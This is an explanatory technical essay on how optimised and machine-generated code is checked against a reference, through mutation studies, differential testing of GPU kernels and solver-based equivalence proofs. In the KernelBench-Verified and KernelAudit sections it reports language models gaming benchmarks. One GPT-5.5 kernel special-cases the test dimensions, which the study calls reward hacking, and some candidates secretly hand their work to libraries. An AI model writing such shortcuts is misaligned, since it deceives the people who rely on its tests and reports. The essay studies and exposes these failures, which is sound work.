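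In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues define mutational robustness as the fraction of random changes to a program that are neutral, meaning that all its tests still pass. Schulte's dissertation, *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, gives the full design of the experiment, which covered 22 programs with over 150,000 lines of code and 23,151 tests. For each program, the researchers made 200 variants by copying a random piece of code to another place, 200 by deleting a piece and 200 by swapping two. To avoid overstating robustness, they changed only code that the tests execute, excluded variants of the source that compiled to the same machine instructions, and counted variants that failed to compile or ran far too long as broken.

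On average, 36.8 per cent of the changes were neutral, and the lowest value for any program was 21.2 per cent. Better tests lowered the average but had little effect on the minimum. The average was 43.7 per cent for 14 open-source programs with their developers' own tests, 29.8 per cent for a group of programs with unusually thorough tests, and 26.7 per cent for four sorting programs whose tests execute every instruction. The minimum was between 21 and 22.1 per cent in all three groups.

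A neutral change is not necessarily a fault. Schulte examined 35 neutral variants of a bubble sort by hand, and all of them still sorted correctly.

| Difference from the original | Variants |
|---|---|
| Different spacing in the printed output | 12 |
| Internal variables changed without consequence | 10 |
| Extra or redundant computation | 6 |
| Equivalent or redundant condition | 3 |
| No explicit return value | 2 |
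| Change in unreachable code | 1 |
| An optimisation removed | 1 |

Bubble sort is short and its tests are complete, so this sample is weak evidence about larger programs. Even here, 12 of the 35 variants changed the output in a way the tests did not check, and several did extra work. Another experiment gives better evidence that neutral variants can differ in ways that matter. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs, generated 5,000 neutral variants, and ran them on tests they had held back. For eight of the programs, at least one variant no longer had the bug. They present this as a method of repair, but it also means that a program's behaviour on an important input can change, for better or worse, while every available test still passes.

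Silent changes can also accumulate. Schulte applied 250 neutral changes, one after another, to an insertion sort of fewer than 200 lines, and the program still passed its tests after each one. An optimising search can move just as far from its reference program, and the tests have to detect the combined effect of the changes.

William Langdon's experiments suggest one reason for this silence. In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (2022), he evolved programs to compute the first 20 Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). Each program was a tree of operations, with the final answer at the root. He ran the search for 1,000 generations without a size limit, which produced ten trees of between 771 and 131,159 operations. Five of them got all 20 numbers right. For every operation in every tree, he then replaced the result with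 a random 32-bit integer while the program was running and recorded whether the final answer changed.

Of 9,743,720 such disruptions, 99.7 per cent did not change the answer. Adding 1 to the result instead of replacing it had almost the same effect, so the size of an error hardly mattered. Errors deeper in the tree were less likely to reach the answer. The fraction of errors remaining after d further operations fell roughly as e^(−d/3) to e^(−d/5), depending on the tree, so 14 to 23 operations were enough to reduce it by a factor of 100. No error from more than 31 levels below the root reached the answer.

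Langdon's explanation is that most operations discard information. For example, an addition that returns 8 may have added 3 and 5 or 2 and 6, and the inputs can't be recovered from the result. If an error changes an operation's inputs but not its result, every later operation proceeds as though there had been no error. In the cases he analysed in the Fibonacci trees, a fifth of the disruptions ended at a multiplication by zero. Almost all the others ended at an operation that looks up an earlier Fibonacci number. This operation returns a default value when its index is invalid, and the disruption had changed one invalid index into another.

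The figure of 99.7 per cent is extreme because the trees evolved without a size limit. Programs evolved this way fill up with operations that contribute nothing, and errors in those operations cannot affect the output. Ordinary software gives lower figures. In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* (2024), Langdon and David Clark mutated an image-processing program written in C. More than 53 per cent of the mutants compiled and gave the same output as the original. In about 10 per cent of cases, an error arose inside the program and vanished before it reached the output. Beyond a depth of 30 nested function calls, almost all errors vanished unless the program's own internal checks caught them.

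Real faults provide the clearest evidence against a general rule. In *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020) took 386 faults that developers had found and fixed, ran the faulty and corrected methods side by side, and compared their internal values. A small example from their paper shows what they were looking for. A faulty program multiplies x by 3 where it should add 2, then takes the remainder after division by 4. For x = 5, the intermediate values are 15 and 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the error vanishes. For x = 4, the remainders are 0 and 2, so the error is visible.

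In 258,372 runs of single methods with real faults, no error vanished, meaning that no run had a wrong internal value but a correct result. The fault was visible from outside in 54 per cent of the runs. In the rest, the input had not triggered an error, so the internal values compared were correct too. With artificial faults, errors vanished in 3.7 per cent of runs. In tests of a whole program, the Closure Compiler, 528 runs executed a real fault, and errors vanished in 60 of them, or 11.4 per cent. All 60 came from four faults. The collection of real faults contains only those that somebody noticed, so it probably under-represents faults whose errors tend to vanish.

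Depth seems to explain much of the difference. Errors in a short method usually reach its result, while errors deep inside a large program pass through more operations that can erase them. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend checking intermediate results when testing whole systems. This is harder with machine-optimised code, which may no longer calculate the same intermediate values as the reference program.

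An error that vanishes on every permitted input does not affect the declared output. The dangerous errors vanish on most inputs but surface on a few, so they have the low failure rates that selection favours. Langdon's trees had no side effects, so an error that vanished left nothing behind, but in ordinary code the faulty step may already have written to memory.

### The specification and the machine model

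Even a check that covers every input is limited by the specification and machine model it depends on. The argument for this has four premises.

1. A check compares code with a stated requirement, so it cannot detect a breach of a requirement that nobody stated.
2. A proof is about a machine model, and a simulation runs on one. A test on real hardware needs no model, but it records only certain quantities, on particular devices and occasions.
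3. A formal specification can refer only to things that the machine model contains. If the model has no clock, no specification written in its terms can limit running time.
4. Every machine model leaves out something about the physical device.

A proof can therefore establish only that the code is right if the hardware behaves like the model in every respect that matters and the specification includes everything its users need.

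An example from Schulte and colleagues supports the first premise, although they use it for another purpose. The specification is for a function that returns the smallest of three integers in an array. One version compares the three numbers, and another sorts the array and returns its first element. Both meet the specification, but in C a function works on the caller's own array, so the second version also reorders the caller's data, which the specification does not forbid.

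The second and third premises follow from what proofs and specifications are. The fourth is an empirical claim, and Thompson's circuit supports it because his diagram could not show whatever physical effect linked the unconnected cells to the output. Programs on a processor have far less access to such effects than circuits on Thompson's clockless chip had, but they still take time, draw power and heat the chip.

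A model can also be wrong about the things it does contain, and a search may find the error. Shypula and colleagues' most successful network produced faster code that passed the tests and both verifiers for 8.3 per cent of the functions in their final trial. Checking by hand reduced this to 5.9 per cent, so more than a quarter of the accepted rewrites were wrong. The main cause was the verifiers' handling of jumps. For example, both accepted a rewrite of smtp_is_end that jumps to an empty piece of code, but correctly rejected it when the researchers removed the pointless jump, which did not change what the rewrite did. The network had learned to produce such rewrites during training, where they were accepted, and it did the same for functions it had not seen before. A second training method found far fewer improvements, but none of those that passed were false.

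One reply is that a broad enough specification removes the problem. A frame condition rules out every change it does not list, so nobody has to foresee every side effect. This is a good answer for everything in the machine model. A frame condition would have excluded the sorted array, along with any other unwanted write to modelled memory.

A specification can require that a program have "no other effect", but a proof can apply this only to the quantities that the model represents. Taken literally, the requirement would also exclude every program, since running any code takes time and energy. The specification therefore has to state how much of each is acceptable, so its writers must still think of these effects individually.

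They can extend the model, for example by adding a clock, and then prove limits on running time. This is a real gain, and the same model can be used for many programs once it has been built and tested. But a more detailed model has more places where it can be wrong, and the verifiers that Shypula's group used already made mistakes with ordinary jumps. The reply therefore works for any effect that somebody has modelled correctly, but no proof inside the model can show that the model matches the hardware.

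## Testing optimised code against the original

Differential testing runs the reference program and a candidate on the same inputs and compares the results. How strongly a pass indicates that the two programs behave the same depends on which inputs the testers chose and what they compared after each run.

### A compiled kernel as the reference program

AsmEvo, built by Liu and colleagues, uses the original binary as its reference program because the source code of many GPU kernels is unavailable. Some vendors deliver kernels only as compiled files, and some software for running language models generates kernels at run time and keeps only the machine code.

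Before editing a binary, AsmEvo translates it into assembly, a readable form of machine instructions, and back again. The rebuilt file has to match the original byte for byte, except in fields set when the file is finally put together. Otherwise, a later difference in behaviour could come from a faulty translation instead of an edit.

Finding test inputs is also difficult. A compiled kernel receives a block of bytes, some of which are numbers and others addresses of arrays, and the compiled file does not record what they mean. For simple kernels, AsmEvo infers from the file's metadata where each argument is and how large the arrays should be. It then generates synthetic inputs with different dimensions, number formats, boundary values and random seeds.

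This does not work for many kernels in real use, because their arrays may contain the addresses of other arrays. For these kernels, AsmEvo replays a real launch.

1. While the application is running, AsmEvo intercepts one launch of the kernel and copies its arguments, its thread layout and all the memory that the arguments refer to.
2. It runs the original kernel once from this state and stores the contents of the memory afterwards.
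3. For each candidate, it restores the copied memory at the same addresses, so that addresses stored inside arrays remain valid, then runs the candidate and compares the memory with the stored result.

Synthetic inputs can include cases that the application rarely produces, but they may lack relations that real data always have. A replayed launch uses real data but covers only what happened in that launch. Liu's group used captured launches for all eight production kernels in their experiments. Three of these kernels belong to networks that send each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. For these kernels, a captured launch contains the routing of only one batch.

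### What AsmEvo compares

Let O be the original kernel's floating-point output and K the candidate's. The candidate passes on that input if

cos(K, O) ≥ 0.9999 and max |K − O| ≤ 0.001.

The first condition treats the outputs of the original and the candidate as two long vectors and requires the cosine of the angle between them to be close to 1. The second requires every element to be within 0.001 of the correct value. The cosine ignores overall size, so the first condition would accept an output in which every number is twice what it should be. The second normally catches this error, but not if all the correct values are smaller than 0.001 in magnitude, because doubling them changes none by more than 0.001. If the values are in the thousands, the same limit may reject a correct candidate because of ordinary rounding in a long sum.

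Integers have to match exactly. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so rounding cannot explain a difference. An integer may also be an index or an address, where an error of 1 points to the wrong data. AsmEvo also requires an exact match for recorded memory whose meaning it cannot determine.

A guard region is a stretch of memory next to an array, filled with a known pattern before the run. If the pattern has changed afterwards, the kernel wrote outside the array. This detects the most common kind of stray write, in which a loop runs a few steps too far. It misses writes that land beyond the guard region, and it cannot detect reads outside the array. Replaying a launch can catch some of the missed writes, because a stray write into other recorded memory also changes bytes that AsmEvo compares.

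AsmEvo times a candidate only after all these comparisons, so a fast kernel that fails them cannot earn a good score and become the starting point for further edits. On the 30 benchmark kernels, the search tried about 138 candidates per kernel and accepted 5 per cent of them as improvements. All candidates for a kernel were tested on the same inputs, and the search received the reason for each rejection, so a pass is weaker evidence of correctness than it would be for a program chosen without the tests. For the production kernels, Liu's group also installed the optimised versions in the real software and ran that software's own tests, which the search had not used.

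The average speedup was 1.56 for benchmark kernels that perform a single operation and 1.17 for those that combine several. The eight production kernels sped up by factors of 1.007 to 1.34. Liu and colleagues claim equivalence only for the inputs and launch settings they tried, so anyone who wants to use an optimised kernel with arrays of other dimensions has to test it on those first.

### When every test input is positive

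KernelBench is a public benchmark of 250 GPU programming problems. In each, a language model receives a PyTorch program and must write a faster version that gives the same output. The standard test typically fills the input arrays with random numbers between 0 and 1, so a version can be wrong for every negative number and still pass. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, measured the effect of such gaps. They gave seven language models five attempts at each problem and counted only the fastest correct one.

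One of the problems is to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves all others unchanged. The kernel written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 returns any input with 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns unchanged, and runs a proper ReLU kernel on all other inputs. The benchmark always used these dimensions and only positive numbers, so the kernel passed, with a reported 374-fold speedup. When Zhang's group multiplied the inputs by −1, the output was wrong by up to 1.0.

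The prompt included the code that generates the test inputs, so the model had all the information it needed for this shortcut. Zhang and colleagues call it deliberate reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting how the score is computed. Testing other dimensions would not have exposed the shortcut, because the kernel computes ReLU correctly for them.

Their hidden tests therefore keep the dimensions and change the values.

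| Input values | Faults they are likely to expose |
|---|---|
| Original | Basic mistakes |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow and errors that grow with the size of the numbers |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Numbers that round to zero and divisions by very small numbers |
| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that work only for positive numbers |

The negated inputs caught the most failures. The two changes of scale exposed a different kind of fault. For example, one GPT-5.5 kernel had to compute a variance, a measure of how widely numbers are spread. It took the mean of the squares and subtracted the square of the mean. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but when the two terms are large and nearly equal, rounding can erase the difference between them. The variance of 10,000 and 10,001 is 0.25, but in single precision both terms round to 100,010,000 and the result is 0. On the standard inputs, the kernel's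 output was accurate to within 0.0001. The error rose to 0.236 when the inputs were multiplied by 3 and to 0.089 when they were multiplied by 0.01.

Keeping the dimensions fixed was deliberate. Programmers often write GPU code for one array size, because the compiler can then optimise loops whose length it knows. But a kernel like Sarkar's softmax, which gave wrong results only for some row lengths, would pass if the benchmark used a length it handles correctly.

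### Wrong kernels that passed the hidden tests

Some faulty kernels passed on all four kinds of input, and Zhang's group found several by having the source code reviewed. The most instructive is a kernel for the hinge loss, a measure of how badly a set of predictions fits its targets. The predictions form a table of 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns, and each column has a target of +1 or −1. The program multiplies every prediction by its target, subtracts the product from 1, replaces negative results with 0 and averages the results.

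The kernel, written by the model Kimi K2.6, used the target of the row instead of the target of the column. In the tests, the predictions were independent random numbers, so each target was compared with 32,768 random numbers either way, and the correct and incorrect averages were almost identical. More tests of this kind would not have exposed the error. In real use, predictions tend to agree with their targets. If every prediction were 0.9 times its target, the correct loss would be 0.1, but the kernel would give a value close to 1.

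Another kernel from the review is harder to judge. It computes running products along each row and stops as soon as the product is exactly 0. The remaining results are then also 0, unless an infinity or an invalid value (NaN) comes later in the row, in which case PyTorch would return NaN. Zhang and colleagues count the kernel as a hack, but it is a legitimate optimisation if the specification permits only finite numbers.

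Zhang's group also removed three problems whose output is always zero. In one of them, the program subtracts the mean of a single number from that number. For each of the three, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned zeros directly and ran between 34 and 235 times as fast as PyTorch. These kernels are correct for every input, so no test can find a fault in them. Including them would have raised the model's average speedup without showing whether it could write fast kernels.

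The tolerance also affects the results. GPT-5.5 solved 99 per cent of the single-operation problems with a tolerance of 0.001, but only 83 per cent with a tolerance of 0.0001. GPU kernels add numbers in a different order from PyTorch, and in sums of a million terms the rounding differences can exceed 0.0001, so the stricter tolerance rejected some correct kernels. It also raised the model's average speedup from 0.90 to 1.25, because many of the rejected kernels were slow.

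### How much of the speedup remained

GPT-5.5's kernels ran on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the standard protocol, but only 0.88 times as fast under the stricter one, which is slower than the code they were meant to replace. No other model did better under the stricter protocol.

Most of this fall came from a fairer baseline. By default, PyTorch multiplies matrices of 32-bit numbers at full precision. A single setting switches it to TF32, a mode that rounds the inputs to fewer digits and uses much faster circuits on the chip. KernelBench left this setting off, so a kernel could look faster than PyTorch just by using TF32, which PyTorch could have used too. Zhang and colleagues switched it on for PyTorch as well.

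For single operations, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline lowered it to 0.90. For chains of operations, the average fell from 1.67 to 0.88. The new baseline accounted for nearly all of that fall, and the hidden tests took off only another 0.03. Many of the chains contain matrix multiplications, which TF32 speeds up. Shortcuts are easiest in simple operations such as ReLU, which contain no matrix multiplications.

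For 35 of the 250 problems (14 per cent), at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. Of these 35 problems, 26 were single operations. The 14 per cent is a share of problems, not of kernels, because one faulty kernel from any model was enough for a problem to count.

Zhang's group also measured peak memory use, which comparing outputs cannot show. They reset PyTorch's record of the peak, ran the kernel once and read the new value. Of GPT-5.5's kernels, 28 per cent had a higher peak than the PyTorch program. The share with a lower peak fell from 82 per cent for single operations to 36 per cent for whole neural networks. In one case, code written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash stored rearranged copies of a network's weights to save time, but it ran at about a quarter of PyTorch's speed and raised peak memory use by 81 per cent.

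Extra memory use did not count as a failure in the study, but it can crash a system that has little memory to spare. The measurement also covers only memory requested through PyTorch, so it misses any that a kernel requests directly from the GPU's driver.

### An audit of six checkers

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing checkers on 716 candidates, most of them from published collections of machine-generated kernels. It judged separately whether each candidate's outputs were right, whether the candidate did the work itself where the task required this, and whether the reported time covered all the work.

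For the first question, the audit derives its tolerance from the reference program. It runs the reference program in 32-bit and in 64-bit arithmetic, and the difference shows how strongly rounding affects that particular calculation. If r is the reference program's value for one element and k the candidate's, the candidate passes when

|k − r| ≤ a + ρ · |r|.

Here a is four times the 99th percentile of the absolute differences between the two reference runs, and ρ is four times the 99th percentile of the relative differences. Both have small minimum values. If ρ would exceed 0.001, the audit gives no verdict on the outputs. The tolerance adjusts to the size of the numbers and the difficulty of the calculation, which avoids the main weakness of AsmEvo's fixed limit.

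The audit also calls each candidate several times in succession. One kernel gave the right output on the first call but wrong outputs on the second and third, with 75 per cent of the elements outside the tolerance. Either the first call left behind something that affected the later ones, or the kernel relied on whatever was already in its memory. A test that runs each candidate only once would miss this fault.

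### Replacing a library result with noise

The second question matters when the task is to write a new kernel. A candidate can contain a kernel that does nothing useful and leave the real work to PyTorch or one of NVIDIA's libraries. Its outputs are correct for every input, so comparing outputs cannot detect this. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the candidate's own kernel only copies data while PyTorch does the matrix multiplication. The paper also examines two models that other groups had trained to write kernels. Both produced more invalid code of this kind than the models they were trained from.

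Li's group tests whether a candidate's output depends on its library calls, because a list of the calls does not show whether the candidate used a library for work the task forbids. The candidate may call a library for something the task allows, such as reserving memory, or call it and ignore the result.

1. They run the candidate and record the library operations it uses, then select those that do a substantial share of the work.
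2. They run it again with the same inputs and random seed, but overwrite the results of the selected operations with noise that has similar statistical properties.
3. If any element of the final output changes by more than 0.1 per cent, the output depends on the selected operations.
4. The candidate fails if the task forbids using a library for that work. If they had selected several operations, they also replace each one separately.

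One candidate contained a new convolution kernel that did not compile on the test machine, so its surrounding code silently used PyTorch's convolution instead. Three of the six checkers accepted the candidate. Adding noise to PyTorch's convolution drastically changed the output, which proved that the candidate depended on it. This method does not work for calls that bypass PyTorch, so for these the audit records which kernels the GPU runs and compares their names with a list of 23,666 names from two NVIDIA libraries.

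*KernelGenBench*, a benchmark by Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026), takes the opposite approach with a simpler test. It replaces the candidate's own kernel with one that does nothing and runs the program again. If the output stays the same, the kernel contributed nothing to it. However, a candidate can pass this test if its kernel only copies the data and a library multiplies the copies, because removing the kernel still changes the output. The same candidate fails the noise test because its output also depends on the library's multiplication.

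Passing work to a library breaks the task's rules, but it is usually harmless to someone who only wants fast and correct code. This affects how to read the audit's results.

### What the checkers accepted and rejected

In the audit, 172 candidates passed, 397 failed and 147 had no verdict. Excluding those with no verdict, between 51.7 and 66.9 per cent of the candidates that a checker had accepted failed the audit, depending on the checker.

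| Checker | Tolerance | Accepted candidates that failed the audit | The same, without controls and handwritten kernels | Of these accepted candidates, wrong outputs | Sound candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 0.01 | 56.4% | 49.7% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| KernelBench | 0.0001 | 65.8% | 62.2% | 6.2% | 9.9% |
| KernelGYM | 0.01 | 66.9% | 63.8% | 10.3% | 5.2% |
| robust-kbench | 0.00001 | 63.7% | 61.2% | 5.2% | 12.2% |
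| DeepReinforce | 0.01 | 62.6% | 58.1% | 11.0% | 6.4% |
| MusaCoder | 0.01 | 51.7% | 52.4% | 10.4% | 8.1% |

Sound candidates here are the 172 that passed the audit. The pool included 60 controls that Li's group built to call NVIDIA's libraries, and eight handwritten kernels. Excluding these changes the rates by only a few percentage points, but it changes the ranking of the checkers because MusaCoder checks for the kind of call that the controls contain. MusaCoder accepted one of the 56 controls that failed the audit, while the other checkers each accepted between 39 and 56. The remaining candidates came from published collections and were not a random sample of the code that models write, so none of the rates describes ordinary use.

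Most failures were breaches of the rule against using libraries. Far fewer were wrong outputs, which occurred in 5 to 11 per cent of the accepted candidates, excluding controls and handwritten kernels. Li's group itself applied the library rule to the two largest collections, whose original prompts had not banned library use in general.

Three of the checkers, KernelGYM, KernelBench and robust-kbench, do little besides comparing outputs. As their tolerance tightens from 0.01 to 0.0001 and then to 0.00001, the share of wrong outputs among accepted candidates falls from 10.3 to 6.2 and then 5.2 per cent, but the share of sound candidates rejected rises from 5.2 to 9.9 and then 12.2 per cent. Other differences between the checkers may contribute, since a rejection can also mean that the checker could not run the candidate.

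For the third question, the audit found no candidates that interfered with the timing. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the audit also missed a planted candidate that moved its work to a part of the GPU's schedule the clock did not cover.

### How the audit compared with people's judgement

Two people independently examined 120 of the candidates without knowing the verdicts of the audit or the checkers. They disagreed about 29, and a third person decided those cases. After weighting the sample to represent the whole pool and leaving out undecided cases, Li and colleagues estimate that the audit failed 96 per cent of the candidates that people considered defective and passed only 63 per cent of those they considered sound.

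Part of the second figure reflects different rules, since the reviewers allowed candidates to use a library if this was declared. One handwritten kernel spent 99.6 per cent of its GPU time in NVIDIA's library and included a declaration that its matrix multiplications were unchanged. The audit failed it, but both reviewers considered it sound. For the two largest collections, the reviewers' labels imply that 44 to 52 per cent of accepted candidates were defective, compared with 56 to 71 per cent in the audit. The checkers therefore accepted many defective candidates under either set of rules, but the audit's defect rates are probably too high for anyone who permits declared library use.

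The reviewers also found a side effect that the audit had missed. The candidate was written for one of the constant-zero problems that Zhang's group excluded. While running, it replaced a function shared by all objects of its type with one that returned a stored zero. The first object gave the right output in 16 tests, but a new object that the reviewers created afterwards had no stored value and returned nothing. The audit had not passed this candidate, but only because it withholds a pass on every problem with a constant output.

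### The price of caution

Li's group then tested what would happen if a system used only candidates that had passed the audit. They took 232 tasks with five candidates each, and at least one candidate passed for 62 tasks (26.7 per cent). Of the 62 candidates selected, the reviewers considered 60 sound and one defective, and nobody had reviewed the other. The defective share was therefore between 1.6 and 3.2 per cent. The six existing checkers would have supplied a candidate for 40 to 91 per cent of the tasks, but 15 to 41 per cent of those candidates were defective.

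The low coverage was mostly due to missing evidence. Of the 1,160 candidates, 187 failed and 789 had no verdict, and for most candidates Li's group relied on older, less complete audit records instead of rerunning the full audit. A complete audit might cover more tasks. The benefit was also small where the audit gave a verdict, since only six of the 232 tasks received a qualifying candidate with a reliably measured speedup. Many of the others had no usable timing, so some may also have been faster.

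### Which side effects each design can detect

Zhang's group reports that GPT-5.5 solved 98.4 per cent of the problems even with the hidden tests, whereas more than half of the accepted candidates failed Li's audit. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang's study counted a problem as solved if one of five attempts produced a correct kernel, and it let kernels call any library. The switch to TF32 removed much of the reward for such calls but still allowed them.

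The designs also differ in the effects they can detect.

| Effect | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output for other values | On the inputs tried | In four ranges of values | In a series of 16 tests |
| Wrong output for other dimensions | With some synthetic inputs | No | Where the task allows other dimensions |
| Writes outside the output array | Yes, in guard regions and recorded memory | No | No |
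| Wrong output on later calls | No separate test | No | Yes, over three calls |
| Higher memory use | No | Yes, but not a reason to reject | No |
| Work left to a library | Not relevant | No | Yes |

Li's audit gives each candidate its own copy of the inputs and lets the candidate overwrite it, so the audit would accept the function that finds the smallest of three numbers by sorting the caller's array. If the array contained integers, AsmEvo would detect the change when replaying a launch, because integers have to match the original's result exactly.

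A candidate can also change a setting that stays changed after it finishes. PyTorch's TF32 setting applies to the whole program, so a candidate that switches it on lowers the precision of later matrix multiplications in unrelated code. Li's group found a similar setting, for convolutions, in the source of one candidate that had passed, but their audit does not check which precision is in effect while a program runs.

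All three groups can detect a data race only if it changes something they compare during a test. They time candidates to measure speed but don't test whether running time depends on the input's values, so a kernel that leaks a secret through its running time would pass.

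## Proving that the optimised code computes the same function

Testers can try only a few of the possible inputs. A solver can cover every permitted input at once if both programs can be translated into logical formulas. It searches for an input on which the two programs' outputs differ, and if it establishes that there is none, it has proved that the programs are functionally equivalent. Equivalence is undecidable in general, but this method works well for short pieces of code without loops.

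### The average of two bytes

Suppose the reference program takes two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 255 and returns their average, rounded down, as (a + b) / 2. A search proposes this instead:

(a AND b) + ((a XOR b) >> 1)

AND keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and XOR keeps those that are 1 in exactly one of them. The shift ">> 1" moves all digits one place to the right, which halves a number and drops the remainder. The formula works because a + b always equals 2 · (a AND b) + (a XOR b).

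In 8-bit arithmetic, sums wrap around at 256. For 200 and 100, the reference program computes the sum as 44 instead of 300 and returns 22. The candidate adds 64 and 86 and returns 150, the true average.

A solver compares the two programs bit by bit. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the digits at position i, counted from 0 on the right, and cᵢ the carry into that position. The sum then has the digit

sᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ XOR cᵢ,

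and the next carry, cᵢ₊₁, is 1 if at least two of aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ are 1. The candidate's operations translate in the same way. A final formula requires at least one output bit to differ, and the solver tries to make all the formulas true together. It sets some bits, works out what follows from them, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

The solver succeeds here, and might return 200 and 100 as its example. The seven lower bits of the two results always agree. The top bit of the reference program's result is always 0, while the candidate's top bit equals c₈, the carry that the reference program loses, which is 1 for 32,640 of the 65,536 pairs of inputs. Tests that draw numbers evenly from the whole range would expose the difference almost at once, but tests that use only numbers below 128 never would.

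If the specification permits only numbers below 128, a₇ and b₇ are both 0. Then c₈ cannot be 1, whatever the other 14 bits are, so the solver finds that no differing input exists. This proves equivalence for all 16,384 permitted pairs without trying each one. The same argument works for 64-bit numbers, where trying every pair would be impractical.

Without that restriction, an equivalence checker has to reject the candidate, although the candidate is right and the reference program is wrong. It would accept another candidate that made the same overflow error as the reference program, since any code proved equivalent to that program has the same faults. The remedy is a better specification, such as one that calculates the sum with nine bits, which agrees with the candidate on every pair.

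### STOKE: random search with a solver check

*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013) describes STOKE, a system that combines a solver with a random search through x86 machine instructions. On the paper's benchmarks, the solver could check fewer than 100 candidates per second, while an emulator could run almost 500,000 tests per second. STOKE therefore uses tests to guide the search and calls the solver only for candidates that pass them all.

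1. STOKE changes the current program at random. It replaces an operation, an operand or a whole instruction, swaps two instructions, or removes one.
2. It runs the new version on the test inputs, 32 by default, and counts the output bits that differ from the reference program's. Crashes and reads of undefined data add to the count.
3. It adds an estimate of running time, based on the average time each instruction takes. The total is the cost.
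4. It always keeps a change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by d, STOKE keeps it with probability e^(−0.1·d), which is 37 per cent for d = 10.
5. If no output bit differs on any test, the solver compares the candidate with the reference program. Any input on which they differ becomes a new test.

Step 4 lets the search pass through wrong programs on the way to better ones. The bit count in step 2 also helps, because a right-or-wrong test would not show whether a wrong program was getting closer to correct.

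However, a program with few wrong bits can still be far from correct. A function that rounds a number up to the next power of two returns a result with a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns 0 is wrong by only one bit per test. STOKE could not build a correct program from random instructions for three benchmark functions with similar problems, but it could still improve the reference program step by step.

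STOKE's best-known result is a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a cryptography library. The reference program had 116 lines of unoptimised machine code. STOKE's version had 11 instructions and replaced four multiplications with a single wider one. It ran 1.6 times as fast as GCC's optimised code and slightly faster than the library's handwritten version.

To keep the solver fast enough, Schkufza and colleagues had it treat 64-bit multiplication and division as unknown functions, assuming only that equal inputs give equal results. Anything it proves this way also holds for real multiplication, but it cannot prove, for example, that x · 2 equals x + x. This makes the OpenSSL result puzzling. Schkufza and colleagues report that STOKE verified the new routine automatically, but combining four multiplications into one requires rules of arithmetic that the solver was not given, and they do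 not explain how the check succeeded.

STOKE's other simplification is to assume that code reaches the stack, the memory where a function keeps its temporary values, only at fixed distances from the stack pointer. This lets it treat each stack location as a separate named variable. The proof does not cover code that reaches the stack through any other pointer.

### Loops

STOKE optimises only code without loops, so in a program with loops it works on the pieces between the jumps. One benchmark doubles every number in a linked list, a chain in which each item holds the address of the next. STOKE replaced the multiplication with a faster shift, but it could not remove a needless copy to and from memory in each iteration, because that required a change outside the loop. The resulting code was slower than GCC's.

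Loops are difficult because the number of iterations can depend on the input, so no formula of fixed length describes the whole calculation. A bounded checker, like the verifiers that Shypula's group used, writes out the first few iterations and ignores longer runs. If the original code adds up a whole array, a checker with a bound of four would accept a candidate that adds up only the first four elements, which is much faster on long arrays.

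A checker can avoid the bound by aligning the two loops. Suppose the reference program adds one element per iteration to a total s, and a candidate adds two per iteration to a total t. The checker pairs every two iterations of the reference program with one of the candidate. It then tries to prove that after each group of iterations, s = t and both programs have reached the same element.

1. At the start, both totals are 0 and both programs are at the first element.
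2. If the totals and positions are equal before a group, they are equal after it. The reference program adds x and then y, while the candidate adds x + y, and integer addition gives the same total either way.
3. If the totals are equal when the loops end, so are the outputs.

None of these steps contains a loop, so a solver can settle each one. Together they prove by induction that the code is equivalent for every array of even length. Odd lengths need one further step for the leftover element.

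The hard part is finding the right groups and the right relation between the variables. Rahul Sharma and colleagues extended STOKE to loops in 2013, and Berkeley Churchill and colleagues published a method for aligning programs in 2019. Alignment is easiest when the candidate keeps some of the reference program's structure. If a search replaces a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n with n(n + 1)/2, the candidate has no iterations to pair with those of the loop. The checker then has to derive that the total after i iterations is i(i + 1)/2.

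### Faults in equivalence checkers

A solver's proof holds for the code only if the formulas represent it correctly. Both of Shypula's verifiers accepted the faulty rewrite of smtp_is_end, the mail-server function, because their formulas misrepresented it.

Shypula and colleagues include one verifier's log for this rewrite. The verifier compared four pairs of paths through the two versions and declared them all equivalent. For two pairs, the log shows that the verifier finished early without modelling memory. Since the correct result depends on bytes in memory, this omission may have contributed to the error, as may the handling of jumps, which the researchers suspect.

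The comparisons could also miss errors because of how the researchers chose what to compare. To decide which registers counted as a function's outputs, they compared GCC's unoptimised and optimised versions and dropped any register in which the two differed. Then they checked whether the two versions also agreed on the heap, a region of memory that functions reach through pointers. If they did not, later comparisons for that function ignored the heap, so a rewrite could store wrong data there and still pass.

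### Checking each compilation

Ordinary compilers can also change what a program does if one of their optimisations has a bug. Xavier Leroy dealt with this by proving an entire C compiler, CompCert, correct, but such a proof takes a great deal of work. Translation validation, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman described in 1998, instead checks each compiled program against its source. The compiler can then have bugs, as long as the validator detects any that affect the program being compiled.

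Alive2, by Nuno Lopes and colleagues, is a tool for proving that LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, has optimised a function without changing what it computes. It compares the versions before and after optimisation in LLVM's intermediate language, which lies between source code and machine instructions.

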